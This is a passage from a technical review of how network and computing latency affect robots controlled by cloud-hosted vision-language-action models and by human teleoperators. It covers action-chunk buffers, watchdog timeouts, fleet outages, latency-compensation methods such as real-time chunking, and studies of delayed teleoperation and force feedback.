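Software seems to explain much of this. π0.5, the successor to π0, took 458 ms on a Thor in the tests by Yang and colleagues. *Offload or Overload* (Pohland, Foukas and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft and Berkeley, measured 144 ms. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cut the time from 318 ms to 44 ms with more efficient programs and less precise numbers inside the model. Its setup used two image inputs and chunks of ten actions, which makes the task somewhat lighter. Even so, times for the same model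 on the same type of chip ranged from 44 to 458 ms, a wider spread than the difference between Wi-Fi and a distant data centre in VLA-Perf.

With the least precise numbers, the fast version's actions differed measurably from those of the original controller. Xu and colleagues also found that one of the steps, compiling the model, could flip a command to the gripper. The extra speed is of little use if the robot opens its hand when the slower version would have closed it.

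Xu and colleagues also measured 18 models, one of them in two versions, on the Thor without optional improvements, and found response times from 77 ms to 6.3 s. Model size explained very little of this variation, although Jiang and colleagues had calculated that response time rises in proportion to size. The two results are compatible because Jiang's group enlarged one design, while Xu's group compared different designs. A model that generates its actions piece by piece can be 53 times slower than one of similar size that refines a whole chunk of actions in a few passes.

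Other measurements support Jiang and colleagues' finding that a server is faster, but by a smaller margin, which may disappear for a small model with well-tuned software. Pohland and colleagues measured about 60 ms for π0.5 on an A100, an older data-centre chip, compared with 144 ms on the Thor. The optimised version took only 44 ms, though optimising the server's software too would probably restore much of its lead. In *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories*, Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues (2026) compared four models on a Thor and on servers connected over WiFi 7, and the servers were up to about three times faster. VLA-Perf's figures imply a factor of more than four for the H100, one of the server chips they used.

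Real networks are also slower than the assumed ones. VLA-Perf assumes a 5 ms round trip over WiFi 7. Pohland and colleagues measured a few milliseconds on an idle WiFi 6 network, but when other devices were each uploading 50 megabits a second, the average approached 25 ms and the standard deviation reached 50 ms. If both figures belong to the same test, some messages must have taken at least 125 ms, since delays cannot be negative. *vla.cpp* (2026) reports a network component of about 161 ms in two of its setups with a robot arm. The survey *Advancing Multi-Robot Networks via MLLM-Driven Sensing, Communication, and Computation* (2026) budgets 100 ms per answer, or ten answers a second, and assigns 70 to 80 ms of that to the model on a cloud A100, which leaves 20 to 30 ms for the network and the images. Delays on the busy WiFi network alone would often exceed that.

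The images may need more capacity than VLA-Perf assumes. Its upload time over 4G implies roughly 47 kilobytes for all three images. Pohland and colleagues streamed lossless video from three cameras at a higher resolution and 30 frames a second, which took about 100 megabits a second, more than the 80 that VLA-Perf assumes for 5G uploads. Compression reduced this to 12 or 6.5 megabits a second, with some loss of accuracy. A robot that sends images only when it requests a new chunk would need less capacity.

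Cameras and motors add delays that no server can remove. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, measured these delays separately by filming a clock on a screen and a marker on a moving robot arm. The camera's time stamp was 18 ms late, reading out the image took 33 ms, and the arm needed 15 ms to follow a command, a total of 66 ms. Adding VLA-Perf's 8 ms for Wi-Fi 7 gives 74 ms from an event to the robot's response. The total is 94 ms over 5G and 339 ms over 4G to a distant data centre. These totals are only a rough guide because they combine one robot's hardware with another team's calculation, but they suggest that replacing Wi-Fi with a cable would hardly be noticeable. Wu and colleagues also cut the model's computing time from 62 to 22 ms by having it refine each chunk in two passes instead of ten.

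Robots that share a server wait longer for answers. When Pohland and colleagues had an A100 answer four π0.5 requests together, the time rose from 63 to 158 ms, slightly longer than each robot would have waited for its own Thor. When a mapping program shared the chip without limits, π0.5 took 230 per cent longer. Restricting the mapping program to a tenth of the chip nearly eliminated this slowdown but made the mapping much slower.

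Adamopoulos and colleagues built software to manage this queue. Running eight models on a four-chip server, it could serve up to 64 robots and still answer 98 per cent of requests on time. At that rate, a robot that sends two requests a second gets a late answer about every 25 seconds. Whether the delay is noticeable depends on how many actions the robot has left to carry out.

### How much time a buffer buys

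Fifty actions carried out at 50 a second last exactly one second. It would be wrong to conclude that the robot can always bridge an outage of one second, because part of the chunk is out of date on arrival and the robot uses up more of it before the next answer is due. What remains at that point is

reserve = length of chunk − time between requests − latency

π0 typically gets a new request every 500 ms, according to Adamopoulos and colleagues. With a one-second chunk and a latency of 28 ms, the reserve is 0.47 s. With 273 ms it shrinks to 0.23 s. An answer that is late by less than this does no harm, and one that is later leaves the arm without instructions. A robot that waits until its chunk is empty before asking again has no reserve at all, and pauses after every chunk.

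Requesting actions more often increases the reserve but puts more load on the server. Longer chunks add little computing time. Jiang and colleagues calculated that raising π0's chunk from 50 to 250 actions would lengthen the response on a B100 by 11 per cent. That would give a buffer of five seconds, but the last actions would be based on a five-second-old view of the room. This may be acceptable when the robot is lifting boxes off a shelf that nobody else is using, but it is a bad idea when a child is in the room.

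Robots can make better use of a delayed answer by predicting what will have changed by the time it arrives. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) reports a small trial with a robot arm in which a system designed for this purpose succeeded 70 to 80 per cent of the time with an extra second of delay, while a rival method failed every time.

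None of this works for balance, because a stored sequence of leg movements cannot correct for a push that comes after the server computed the sequence. By the pendulum formula, a 2 cm error would grow to more than 50 cm in one second, although the robot would have fallen by then and the formula would no longer apply.

### Availability and failures across a fleet

A robot that uses a cloud model needs at least three things to work at once: the Wi-Fi, the site's internet connection and the provider's service. Suppose each is available 99.9 per cent of the time and they fail independently. The chance that all three are working is 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999, or about 99.7 per cent. At least one would be down for about 26 hours a year, compared with just under nine hours for each alone.

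The 99.9 per cent is an assumption, not a measurement of any robot's connection, and the yearly total doesn't show how the downtime is spread. Twenty-six hours could be one very bad day, in which the robot would lose a day's work, or some 94,000 gaps of one second each, about 260 a day. The short gaps might be worse for a robot with a reserve of half a second, since each could interrupt a task.

A second connection greatly reduces downtime if it fails independently of the first. Two such links, each available 99.9 per cent of the time, would be down together for about half a minute a year. A mobile network that backs up the site's internet connection may come close to this, unless both depend on the same cable or power supply. A backup link does not help when the provider's servers fail.

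For a fleet, it also matters whether the robots fail together. Suppose 100 robots each run their model on an onboard computer that is down 0.1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The fleet loses an average of 876 robot-hours a year, spread over many separate failures. Most of the time every robot is working, and the chance that five or more are down at any given moment is less than one in ten million. If all 100 robots instead use one server that is also down 0.1 per cent of the time, the fleet still loses 876 robot-hours a year, but all the robots are down together for a total of just under nine hours.

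A technician can walk over to one robot that has stopped in an aisle, but a hundred stopped robots may block the aisles, and some will be holding something. When the server returns, all the robots may request a new chunk at once, and the measurements with four simultaneous requests suggest that the answers will be slow.

### Setting the watchdog

The designer has to decide how long the robot should wait before it treats the link as lost. Suppose the server sends a short "still here" message 50 times a second, or 180,000 times an hour, and 1 per cent of the messages go missing at random. The watchdog stops the robot after a set number of messages in a row go missing.

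| Missing messages before a stop | Waiting time | False stops per robot | Extra separation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 ms | About 18 an hour | 10 cm |
| 3 | 60 ms | About one every six hours | 16 cm |
| 5 | 100 ms | About one every six years | 26 cm |
| 25 | 500 ms | Practically none | 1.3 m |

The last column uses the earlier example, with a robot moving at 1 m/s and a person at 1.6 m/s. On these figures, 100 ms looks like an excellent choice because it causes almost no false stops, and the robot and person get only 26 cm closer in that time.

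However, wireless messages tend to get lost or delayed in bursts rather than at random, for instance when the robot walks behind a metal shelf or other devices start uploading. One 200 ms burst an hour would trigger the 100 ms watchdog each time, but not the 500 ms one. The 125 ms delays that Pohland and colleagues measured on busy Wi-Fi would also have been long enough to trigger the 100 ms watchdog. The designer therefore needs to know how long the gaps last at the actual site, which is hard to tell from the average delay.

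With a waiting time of 60 ms, one robot would make a false stop about every six hours, but a fleet of 100 would make 18 an hour. Staff who have to restart a robot every three minutes will be tempted to lengthen the waiting time. If the robot relies on the link to avoid people, lengthening it to half a second adds more than a metre to the distance it has to keep from them.

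## Experiments that delay or cut the link to an AI model

The reserve formula above counts how many actions a robot has left while it waits for a server, but it doesn't measure how useful those actions still are. A server's answer becomes less useful as it ages. Researchers have measured this effect mostly by adding artificial delay between a VLA and a robot arm, often in simulation. They have also tested several remedies, some of which need much more computing power on the robot than others.

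### Why a late answer does harm

If a robot's hand is moving towards a cup at 30 cm/s and the server takes 0.3 s to answer an image with a chunk of commands, the hand moves 9 cm before the commands arrive. If the chunk lists positions, its first commands pull the hand back to where it was. If it lists displacements, the hand repeats the 9 cm movement and may knock the cup over. *VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a mismatch between the period the model plans for, which starts when the camera takes the picture, and the period in which the robot carries out the plan, which starts later.

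Discarding the outdated start of the chunk, as *SENTINEL* does, helps with the position of the hand but doesn't ensure that the new chunk continues the robot's current motion. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of an arm that has to get past an obstacle. The current chunk takes the arm over it. Using a new observation, the model then plans a route underneath, but this plan arrives seven actions later, when the arm is already moving up. Switching to it would cause a violent jerk. Averaging the two plans, a common way to smooth such transitions, could steer the arm into the obstacle.

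The robot could also stop and wait for each answer. But the pauses change how the arm moves, and a model trained on continuous movements may handle the resulting situations badly.

The robot's computer can use the commands still pending to predict where the hand will be in 0.3 s, but it can't predict changes that the robot doesn't cause, such as someone moving a cup.

Delayed images can sharply reduce a controller's success rate. Most of these studies use *LIBERO*, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks in four groups of ten. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* reports that a VLA called OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 93 to 99 per cent of attempts, depending on the group, when it received current images, and in 4 to 26 per cent when the images were between one and ten steps old. Nishio (2026), in *VLA Handover*,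 uses steps of 0.05 s for the same benchmark. If the OpenVLA-OFT tests used steps of the same length, a delay of at most half a second caused this drop.

The researchers gave OpenVLA-OFT the old images without compensating for the delay, so these figures show the size of the problem, not what a well-designed remote system can do. They also compared the model's commands with demonstrated movements, and the average error was about 20 times as large with an image 20 steps old as with a current one.

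### Planning the next chunk during the current one

A robot can request its next chunk early and keep moving while the server computes. Black and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence and at Berkeley developed *real-time chunking*, a way to make the two chunks fit together. The software uses recent delays to estimate how many actions the robot will carry out before the new chunk arrives. It freezes those actions, and the model generates the rest of the new chunk to fit them.

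In one example, a chunk has 16 actions and the delay lasts four. The first four actions of the new chunk copy what the robot is already about to do. The next seven overlap with the rest of the old chunk, and the model may change them, the later ones more freely. The last five are entirely new. The model fills in the actions after the first four much as image software fills in a missing piece of a photograph. This works without retraining for VLAs that produce a chunk by gradually refining random noise, as π0 and π0.5 do.

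The method has a limit that matters for network use. Measured in actions, it requires

delay ≤ actions between requests ≤ chunk length − delay

The right-hand side ensures that the old chunk still has enough actions to cover the wait. Both conditions can hold only if the delay is no more than half the chunk. A chunk of 50 actions at 50 a second lasts one second, so the delay can be at most half a second. The 273 ms that VLA-Perf calculates for 4G and a distant data centre would be within that limit, but a one-second gap in the Wi-Fi would exceed it.

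Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking on 12 simulated tasks with fast movements and on six real tasks in which π0.5 controlled two robot arms. The arms lit a match with delays of more than 300 ms, over 30 per cent of the time covered by each chunk of actions. They also completed the same movement 20 per cent faster than when they paused to wait for each response from the model.

The robot model in *RynnBrain 1.1* (2026) still uses this method. It starts computing a new chunk of 32 actions after every five actions, and its software estimates the computing time as the average of the last ten computing times. That is a sensible estimate for a chip that always takes about the same time, but on busy Wi-Fi many answers would arrive later than the average. By then the robot would have carried out actions that the model had treated as still changeable.

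VLASH, developed by Tang and colleagues, corrects for the robot's own movement. The software adds the pending actions to the arm's current position and gives the model the resulting future position with the current image. Tang and colleagues found that existing VLAs rely on the image and make little use of the position. They therefore trained the models on examples that paired one image with several later positions and the actions for each, so that the models had to use the position to get the action right.

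With VLASH, π0.5 could play table-tennis rallies against people, and the robot reacted up to 11.8 times faster than when it waited for each model output. VLASH adds no computing time, whereas real-time chunking adds some, which lengthens the delay it is meant to hide. But VLASH still uses an old image and does not predict the rest of the scene.

Yang and colleagues compared their own method, EagleVLA, with both of these methods on LIBERO, using π0.5 in every test. The table gives the average success rate over the four groups of tasks. The longest delay, nine steps, would be 0.45 s at 0.05 s a step.

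| Delay | VLASH | Real-time chunking | EagleVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 97% | 96% | 97% |
| 3 steps | 95% | 94% | 96% |
| 5 steps | 87% | 91% | 95% |
| 7 steps | 71% | 92% | 96% |
| 9 steps | 50% | 89% | 96% |

Tang and colleagues' LIBERO tests only covered delays of up to three steps, where the methods hardly differ. Their results therefore don't contradict the poor results for VLASH at longer delays, which come from a team with a competing product. Real-time chunking mainly smooths transitions, but it holds up better than one might expect from that.

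EagleVLA adds a small module with 40 million parameters that predicts how the model's internal description of the scene will change as the robot carries out its pending actions. The module also estimates how reliable its prediction is. When the estimated reliability is low, for instance during a grasp, the large part of the model processes a new image. The module can predict that a cup will rise with the hand that holds it, but not that a person will walk into the picture, because nothing in the pending actions indicates this.

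Yang and colleagues developed EagleVLA to avoid remote computing. On a Jetson Orin, an older and weaker robot chip than the Thor, π0.5 took 1.4 s per answer. Faster software cut this to 0.27 s, and the robot could react in about 0.1 s because it didn't have to run the large part of the model every time. In a test with a physical robot, one with an Orin had to fetch a cloth, fold it and put it away. With ordinary early requests, it fetched the cloth in six of ten attempts, folded it in none and put it away in five. With EagleVLA, it fetched the cloth in all ten, folded it in eight and put it away in nine, about as good as with a desktop graphics card. For delays caused by computing, better software on the robot may be an alternative to a server.

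### Combining an old answer with a fresh local image

In CloudEdgeVLA, a system presented in *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization*, a model with 7 billion parameters in the cloud processes an image and the instruction, then sends back a set of numbers that describe the task and its progress. A much smaller program near the robot works out the movements from the current camera image and the latest numbers it has received, without ever waiting for new ones.

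Such a split only works if the cloud's numbers stay useful as they age. In training, the cloud model therefore processed two images from the same demonstration, a current one and one up to 20 steps older, and the small program had to produce the correct current action from either result. This favours information that stays valid, such as "the bowl goes on the plate", over details that go out of date, such as the exact position of the gripper.

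The researchers then chose the age of the images at random, up to a maximum. The table shows the range of success rates across the four LIBERO groups.

| Maximum age of the images | CloudEdgeVLA | VLASH |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 91.7–97.9% | 93.5–99.6% |
| 10 steps | 83.2–94.4% | 45.6–62.8% |
| 20 steps | 78.1–92.1% | 5.0–28.2% |
| 40 steps | 63.8–78.0% | 0–6.4% |

At 0.05 s a step, 40 steps would take two seconds, and an image would be about one second old on average. Performance dropped most on the long tasks. The system still worked at twice the delay it was trained for.

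The only baselines were VLASH and three ordinary VLAs, and the ordinary ones received old images unchanged. The comparison omits real-time chunking, which did far better than VLASH at long delays in Yang and colleagues' tests. With a two-second delay, real-time chunking would need chunks of at least four seconds, so it might well have failed too, but the result of the ten-step test could have been close.

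VLASH also did worse here than in Yang and colleagues' tests. With random delays of one to ten steps, it succeeded in 46 to 63 per cent of attempts, depending on the group. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it averaged 74 to 86 per cent over fixed delays of one to nine steps. The longer maximum delay explains only part of this gap. VLASH needs a rough estimate of the delay to calculate the arm's future position, and random delays are hard to estimate. If this is the reason, tests with a constant delay make such methods look better than they would on a real network with jitter. The two teams may also have set up VLASH differently.

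In further tests on one group of tasks, with delays of up to ten steps, the full CloudEdgeVLA system succeeded in 94.2 per cent of attempts and OpenVLA-OFT in 3.6 per cent. CloudEdgeVLA succeeded in 80.6 per cent without the local image, and in 84.6 per cent with the local image but no training on old images. Either the local image or the training on old images was therefore enough on its own for most of the improvement over OpenVLA-OFT.

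In the experiment with a real arm, the robot had to put a toy bear in a box. In half of the trials, someone moved the target by up to 10 cm while the arm was reaching. Each percentage in the table is based on ten attempts.

| Added round-trip time | CloudEdgeVLA, still / moved | VLASH, still / moved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 100% / 90% | 100% / 90% |
| 400 ms | 90% / 90% | 60% / 30% |
| 1,000 ms | 80% / 70% | 0% / 0% |

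Ten attempts are enough to show that CloudEdgeVLA was better at 1,000 ms, but too few to estimate its reliability precisely. Eight successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 45 and 97 per cent. The small program also ran on more powerful hardware than the word "edge" suggests, a workstation with an RTX 5080 desktop graphics card. The "cloud" was another desktop card with artificial delay added.

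The researchers warn that a long disconnection can make even the description of the task invalid. They say a real system would still need time stamps on the cloud's answers and a local fallback. When the link fails, a robot that relies on chunks runs out of movements and stops. CloudEdgeVLA's small program keeps producing movements from the last answer it received, however old, and has no input for that answer's age. If the link fails just after an instruction to pour, the robot might go on pouring. A watchdog for this design would have to check the age of the last answer, since the commands to the motors never stop.

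### A small onboard model that calls a large one

A robot could also do most of its work without the server. In a system Nishio proposed, a small VLA on the robot starts every task, and software switches control to a large VLA on a server when the small one seems likely to fail. The tests used SmolVLA as the small model and π0.5 as the large one, and neither needed retraining.

The software checks for two warning signs. It measures how much the scene differs from those in the small model's successful runs, and how much 16 chunks generated by that model for the same moment differ from one another. Either measure can also be high in a run that ends well, so the software acts only when both exceed a threshold. The arm then opens its gripper, returns to its starting position and continues under the large model until the task ends.

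| LIBERO group | Small model alone | Large model alone | With handover | Requests saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 83.8% | 96.8% | 94.4% | 77% |
| Goal | 76.3% | 94.0% | 91.0% | 60% |
| Spatial | 67.3% | 94.0% | 89.7% | 49% |
| Long | 35.0% | 93.2% | 63.6% | 34% |

In the first three groups, handover closed most of the gap between the two models. On Object, one server could support about twelve robots instead of two, if their requests never overlapped. Handover largely failed on the long tasks. There, 71 per cent of attempts needed the large model, which completed only about half of them, perhaps because the small model had already done too much damage or used too much time.

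On Object, predicting failure had no clear advantage over switching after 200 steps, which gave 93.6 per cent success with almost the same number of requests. Returning to the starting position made a large difference. Without it, success on Goal fell from 91.0 to 77.7 per cent, barely better than the small model alone. This manoeuvre is easy for a fixed arm with a block in its gripper, but a humanoid holding a full cup, or halfway down a step with a box, has no such neutral position to return to. It would also drop what it was holding if it began by opening its hand.

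Nishio also varied the typical latency from 0.1 to 1.0 s. With the large model alone, tasks took 3.6 to 5.0 s longer at 1.0 s than at 0.1 s, and success fell by 1.3 to 5.5 percentage points. With handover, the extra time was less than 1.2 s because most attempts never involved the server. These losses are far smaller than OpenVLA-OFT's, partly because the simulation paused whenever the robot waited, so nothing in the scene could go wrong in the meantime.

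The study did not test an outage. The small model's results suggest roughly what the robot could still do if the link failed before a handover. It could complete most of the Object tasks, but only about a third of the long ones. If the link failed after a handover, the robot would have no controller, because the large model keeps control until the task ends. A designer would have to add a way to return control to the small model.

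### Choosing the place and the route for a request

A moving robot can sometimes avoid a bad connection by sending its request from somewhere else. Liu, Ohsita and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity*, tested this in simulation with a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. It had to travel 45 to 55 m through corridors, and a cloud model gave it one waypoint at a time, 5 to 6 m ahead. Each waypoint took about six seconds to compute. The signal map came from Wi-Fi measurements in a real building with weak coverage in parts of its corridors.

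The software estimates how long the upload, the computing and the download will take, and adds a margin. It then looks for a spot on or near the route where the signal is strong enough to upload, and which the robot will reach early enough to get the answer before its waypoint. The robot may make a small detour to use that spot. While the robot waits for the answer, the software steers it away from places where it could not receive one.

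The robot reached its goal in 94.5 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the distance between waypoints, with 55 runs for each distance. A robot that stopped at each waypoint before requesting the next one succeeded in 33 to 42 per cent. It stood still for an average of about three minutes per run, because some of its waypoints lay in dead spots where its requests could not get through. A robot whose fallback is to stop and wait for the link may therefore stay in a dead spot until someone fetches it.

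Sending frequent requests was a fairly good substitute for planning. A robot that sent one every ten seconds succeeded in 78 to 98 per cent of runs, though it needed more requests. Forbidding the robot to enter areas with a weak signal worked less well. With the strictest signal limit and the shortest distance between waypoints, the robot never reached the goal, usually because it found no permitted route to the next waypoint.

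The planner and the simulated network used the same map, so the planner had exact information about where the signal was good. In a real warehouse, the signal changes when someone parks a truck or fills a shelf. Because answers took six seconds, the method is suited to task planning. A robot whose VLA needs several answers a second can't walk to a better spot for each one.

*FogROS2-PLR* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2024) takes an older approach. Its software sends each request over several network connections to duplicate servers and uses whichever answer comes first. Like the backup connection described earlier, this helps most if delays on the different routes are independent.

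In one experiment, a laptop sent camera images to the cloud over two mobile networks during a 50-mile drive along a Californian highway. The average latency was 791 ms on one network and 550 ms on the other, but 289 ms with both together. The slowest 1 per cent of answers took at least 4.8 s and 3.2 s on the single networks, and at least 1.3 s with both. Using both networks reduced the delays greatly, but 1.3 s is still far too slow for a VLA with a one-second chunk. Near Fremont, both networks were slow at once, so their delays were not fully independent.

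Indoors, the benefit was smaller. A Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with one arm, followed a person around an office with good Wi-Fi and 5G coverage. Average latency fell from 97 to 71 ms, and the threshold for the slowest 1 per cent fell from 194 to 160 ms. These are reductions of about 27 and 17 per cent, although the paper gives them as 36 and 33 per cent.

Chen and colleagues also wanted to test what happens when a robot loses one network and has to switch to another. They could not, because the standard communication software of ROS 2, a widely used set of programs for robots, could not switch away from its initial connection. A robot with both Wi-Fi and 5G may therefore lose its link when the Wi-Fi fails, even though the 5G is working. The team measured latency but not whether the robot completed its task, and left a fallback for missed answers to future work.

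### How far these results apply to humanoids

On LIBERO, hardly anything moves unless the robot moves it, so the tests mostly measure how well a robot copes with old information about its own actions. Table tennis and the displaced toy are exceptions. *Robots on the Edge* (Patchou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a study from TU Dortmund, shows how much tighter the limits can be when an object moves by itself. In the study, Spot, the four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, had to catch a falling rod with its arm. A program on an edge server tracked the rod through a camera and sent the command to close the gripper. With less than 10 ms of added delay, the robot caught the rod consistently. From 20 ms, it began to catch the rod late or miss it.

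With 5 ms of network delay, the gripper also took longer on average to complete a command when the program that drives the robot ran on the server (447 ms) than when it ran on a computer mounted on the robot (373 ms). This is probably because each command to Spot involves several messages back and forth, which all have to cross the network when the program runs on the server. The real delay can therefore be considerably longer than a quoted round-trip time.

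In the same study, 25 people used hand gestures and a mixed-reality headset to steer Spot's arm and plug a leaking canister. An extra 100 ms of latency raised the task time by 50 per cent, or nearly a minute, and quadrupled the failure rate. An extra 50 ms had less effect. These results are easy to misapply to AI models, because the test involved no VLA and the main camera already had a latency of 230 ms before Patchou and colleagues added any.

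Nearly all the studies of AI models count successes, which is a poor measure of danger. An attempt to put a toy in a box counts as a success even if the arm brushes someone's hand on the way. A robot that freezes and one that knocks a glass off the table both count as failures. A method that keeps a robot moving on old information could therefore raise both the success rate and the risk of injury. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to record contact forces, distances to people and how long the robot kept moving after its information became useless.

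Apart from the simulated dead spots, the deliberate delays were also short, at most two seconds, and answers kept arriving. No one cut the link to a VLA in the middle of a task to see what the robot did with the object in its hand, or what happened when the link came back.

None of these studies reports a test on a walking humanoid. The real robots were arms, wheeled machines and a Spot, which has four legs and its own balance control. A fixed arm that jerks when it switches to a late chunk may miss its target, but it won't fall because its base is bolted down. When a humanoid's arm jerks, the reaction pushes its body, and the balance controller has to absorb the push using only the support its feet provide. Smooth transitions between chunks may therefore matter more on legged robots than the arm results suggest, and a delay that lowers an arm's success rate by a few percentage points could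 make a humanoid fall.

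## Experiments with human operators controlling robots over a delay

A VLA can send a robot the next second of movement in one message, but a human operator's commands can only be sent as the operator makes each movement. A 200 ms gap in the link therefore leaves a teleoperated arm without a command, whereas a robot with a full action chunk would keep moving. Services such as 1X's Expert sessions depend on the link in this way while a person is steering.

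*ExtremControl* (2026), a teleoperation system for the Unitree G1, was tested with and without advance knowledge of the operator's movement. The robot's hands trailed their targets by only about 20 ms when its controllers were trained with the next 0.64 s of the movement they had to copy. Controllers that received only the operator's current pose trailed further behind, partly because the usual joint controller damps all motion, including motion that should continue. Giving the joint controller the target's speed as well reduced the delay by about 70 ms.

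### Where the delay arises

Before an operator can react to something in the room, the camera has to capture it, software has to compress the video, the network has to carry it and a display has to show it. After the operator reacts, the command goes back over the network, software converts it for the robot's body and the motors carry it out. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), a study on a website of the robot maker AgiBot, adds up the machine's share:

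delay = sending the command + processing it + response of the slowest body part + returning the video

The operator has to wait for the slowest part of the robot that the task needs, so only that part's delay matters. In the AgiBot team's experience, this is usually the gripper, the waist or the base. An extra 100 ms of delay in the gripper adds about 200 ms to picking up an object and putting it down, since the gripper has to close once and open once.

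The network may account for only a small part of the total delay. *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery* gives 70 ms as the typical delay for remote surgery within one country, of which 20 ms is the network's round trip and 50 ms is video compression and decompression. Software that smooths the operator's movements can add more delay than both. The AgiBot team found that some filters took less than 0.01 ms to compute but made the robot trail the operator by over 200 ms at some movement speeds.

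The operator's reaction time adds roughly another 200 ms, and Ji, van den Boom and colleagues (2024) point out that it varies between people and situations.

For humanoids, *ExtremControl* estimated the delays in other groups' systems from published videos, by comparing the motion of the operator's hand with the robot's. The delays in ten systems ranged from 178 to more than 700 ms. Six were above 300 ms, although the paper says that existing systems hover around 200 ms. Luo and colleagues' headset interface took about 427 ms. *ExtremControl*'s own system took 54 ms with wired motion capture and 64 ms with a wireless headset. *Teleopit* (2026) reports 50 to 150 ms for four parts of its humanoid system over Wi-Fi. Most of these figures exclude the time needed to send video back to an operator in another building.

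### Moving, then waiting

In the early 1960s Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell at MIT studied how people would control machines in space. They had operators grasp a small block with a simple manipulator, which moved in two directions and had a gripper, under delays of up to 3.2 s. The operators made a move, stopped until they saw its result and then made the next one. They did this so consistently that the researchers could predict how long a task would take:

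time with delay = time without delay + number of waits × (delay + reaction time)

Suppose hanging a mug on a hook takes 6 s without delay, but with a delay the operator has to wait four times, each time for the delay plus a reaction time of 0.2 s. A delay of 1 s then raises the total to 6 + 4 × 1.2 = 10.8 s, and a delay of 3 s raises it to 18.8 s. If a smaller hook needs more precision, and so eight waits, the totals are 15.6 s and 31.6 s, and each extra second of delay adds 8 s instead of 4 s.

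In *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, Black (1970) tested whether this held for a more capable arm that could also turn its hand. He ran one video tape through two recorders about 67 cm apart, so that each picture reached the screen 3.5 s late. Three students stacked blocks, moved pegs between holes and placed a plate over a peg, in 360 trials altogether. Nobody had told them how to deal with the delay, but all three adopted the move-and-wait strategy. Their tasks took about ten times as long as they did without the delay.

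Most of the added time went into the final, precise positioning. With the plate, a tighter hole made little difference when the picture was live but clearly slowed the students when it was delayed. They also had trouble keeping still while they waited, because even breathing moved the control arm. Black recommended a brake to hold the arm in place. The problem is probably worse for someone who steers a humanoid with their whole body, since they would have to freeze mid-step. Many systems let the operator disconnect briefly, which helps if the robot can hold its pose.

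Move-and-wait protects accuracy only when the operator can set the pace, which is possible when moving a block on a table but not when reacting to a toddler crossing the kitchen. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study for remote surgery, people began to move and pause once the delay exceeded about 1.5 s. This kept them on the path they had to trace but made them slower. When the researchers set the pace, errors kept growing and some participants could not finish within the 90 s allowed.

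With shorter delays, people tend to keep moving and correct their mistakes afterwards. The AgiBot team had operators steer a simulated robot hand to a 2 cm target. This took about 13 s without added delay, 26 s with an extra 200 ms and 62 s with an extra 800 ms. The operators repeatedly overshot, waited and steered back, so the added time was more than 60 times the added delay in both cases. Reducing the delay below about 100 ms hardly helped. The team ran ten trials per condition but doesn't say how many people took part.

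### Why force feedback can become unstable

Black's robot arm gave no sense of touch. His students sometimes pressed it against the table so hard that it could no longer move sideways, and it could take them several moves to notice. With force feedback, the control handle pushes back when the robot touches something, so the students would have felt the arm pressing on the table.

Over a delayed link, though, the handle can start to shake by itself. Suppose the operator pushes the robot's hand towards a wall at 10 cm/s and the link takes 100 ms each way. The operator's hand moves 2 cm past the point of contact before they feel any resistance. The resistance then builds up and drives the handle back. As the handle moves back, it still pushes with forces from 200 ms earlier, when the robot was pressing harder. The operator gets more energy back than they put in, so the next bounce can be bigger.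 Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues (2016), in *Telerobotics*, explain that hard surfaces make this worse, because a tiny movement against them produces a large force.

Engineers often keep a delayed system stable by making it *passive*, meaning that it can't give out more energy than it has received or stored. If the robot, the link and the handle are each passive, the combination is passive too, and the designer doesn't need an exact model of whatever the robot will touch. To keep a delayed link passive, the controller adds damping or changes the signals that the two sides exchange. This dulls what the operator feels. A hard table may seem to be made of rubber, and the robot may feel heavy even when its hand is moving through air. Niemeyer and colleagues describe the same trade-off in systems without delay. A simple, very stable design makes the operator feel the robot's own friction and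 weight, while a design that transmits only the contact force gives a clearer feel but is less stable.

The guarantee also assumes that the robot touches only passive things, such as a wall. This assumption can fail when a person carries the other end of a sofa, because the person can add energy of their own.

How much delay force feedback can tolerate depends on the design. A German robot arm on the International Space Station provided force feedback over a direct radio link with a delay of about 20 ms. An earlier experiment on the Space Shuttle, with a delay of 6 to 7 s, had to do without it. In *Human-Robot Interface for Teleoperated Robotized Planetary Sample Collection and Assembly* (2024), operators with visual and force feedback performed as well as before with a round trip of 1 s. At 2 s, their success rate in fitting a sample into a slot dropped from 90 to 65 per cent because they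 felt the contact too late. The researchers considered the lower rate unacceptable.

### Driving and surgery

People steering a moving machine have trouble at shorter delays. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), ten people drove a mobile robot with delays from 0 to 500 ms, in steps of 100. Both speed and accuracy became significantly worse between 200 and 300 ms. Ten people are too few to establish a general limit, but the AgiBot results also show a large drop in performance at 200 ms.

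A machine's speed matters as much as the delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) found that the network and the steering system together could delay a car's response by up to 750 ms, in which time a car at 20 km/h travels 4.2 m. The researchers consider the car safe only below that speed, based on their judgement rather than a crash test.

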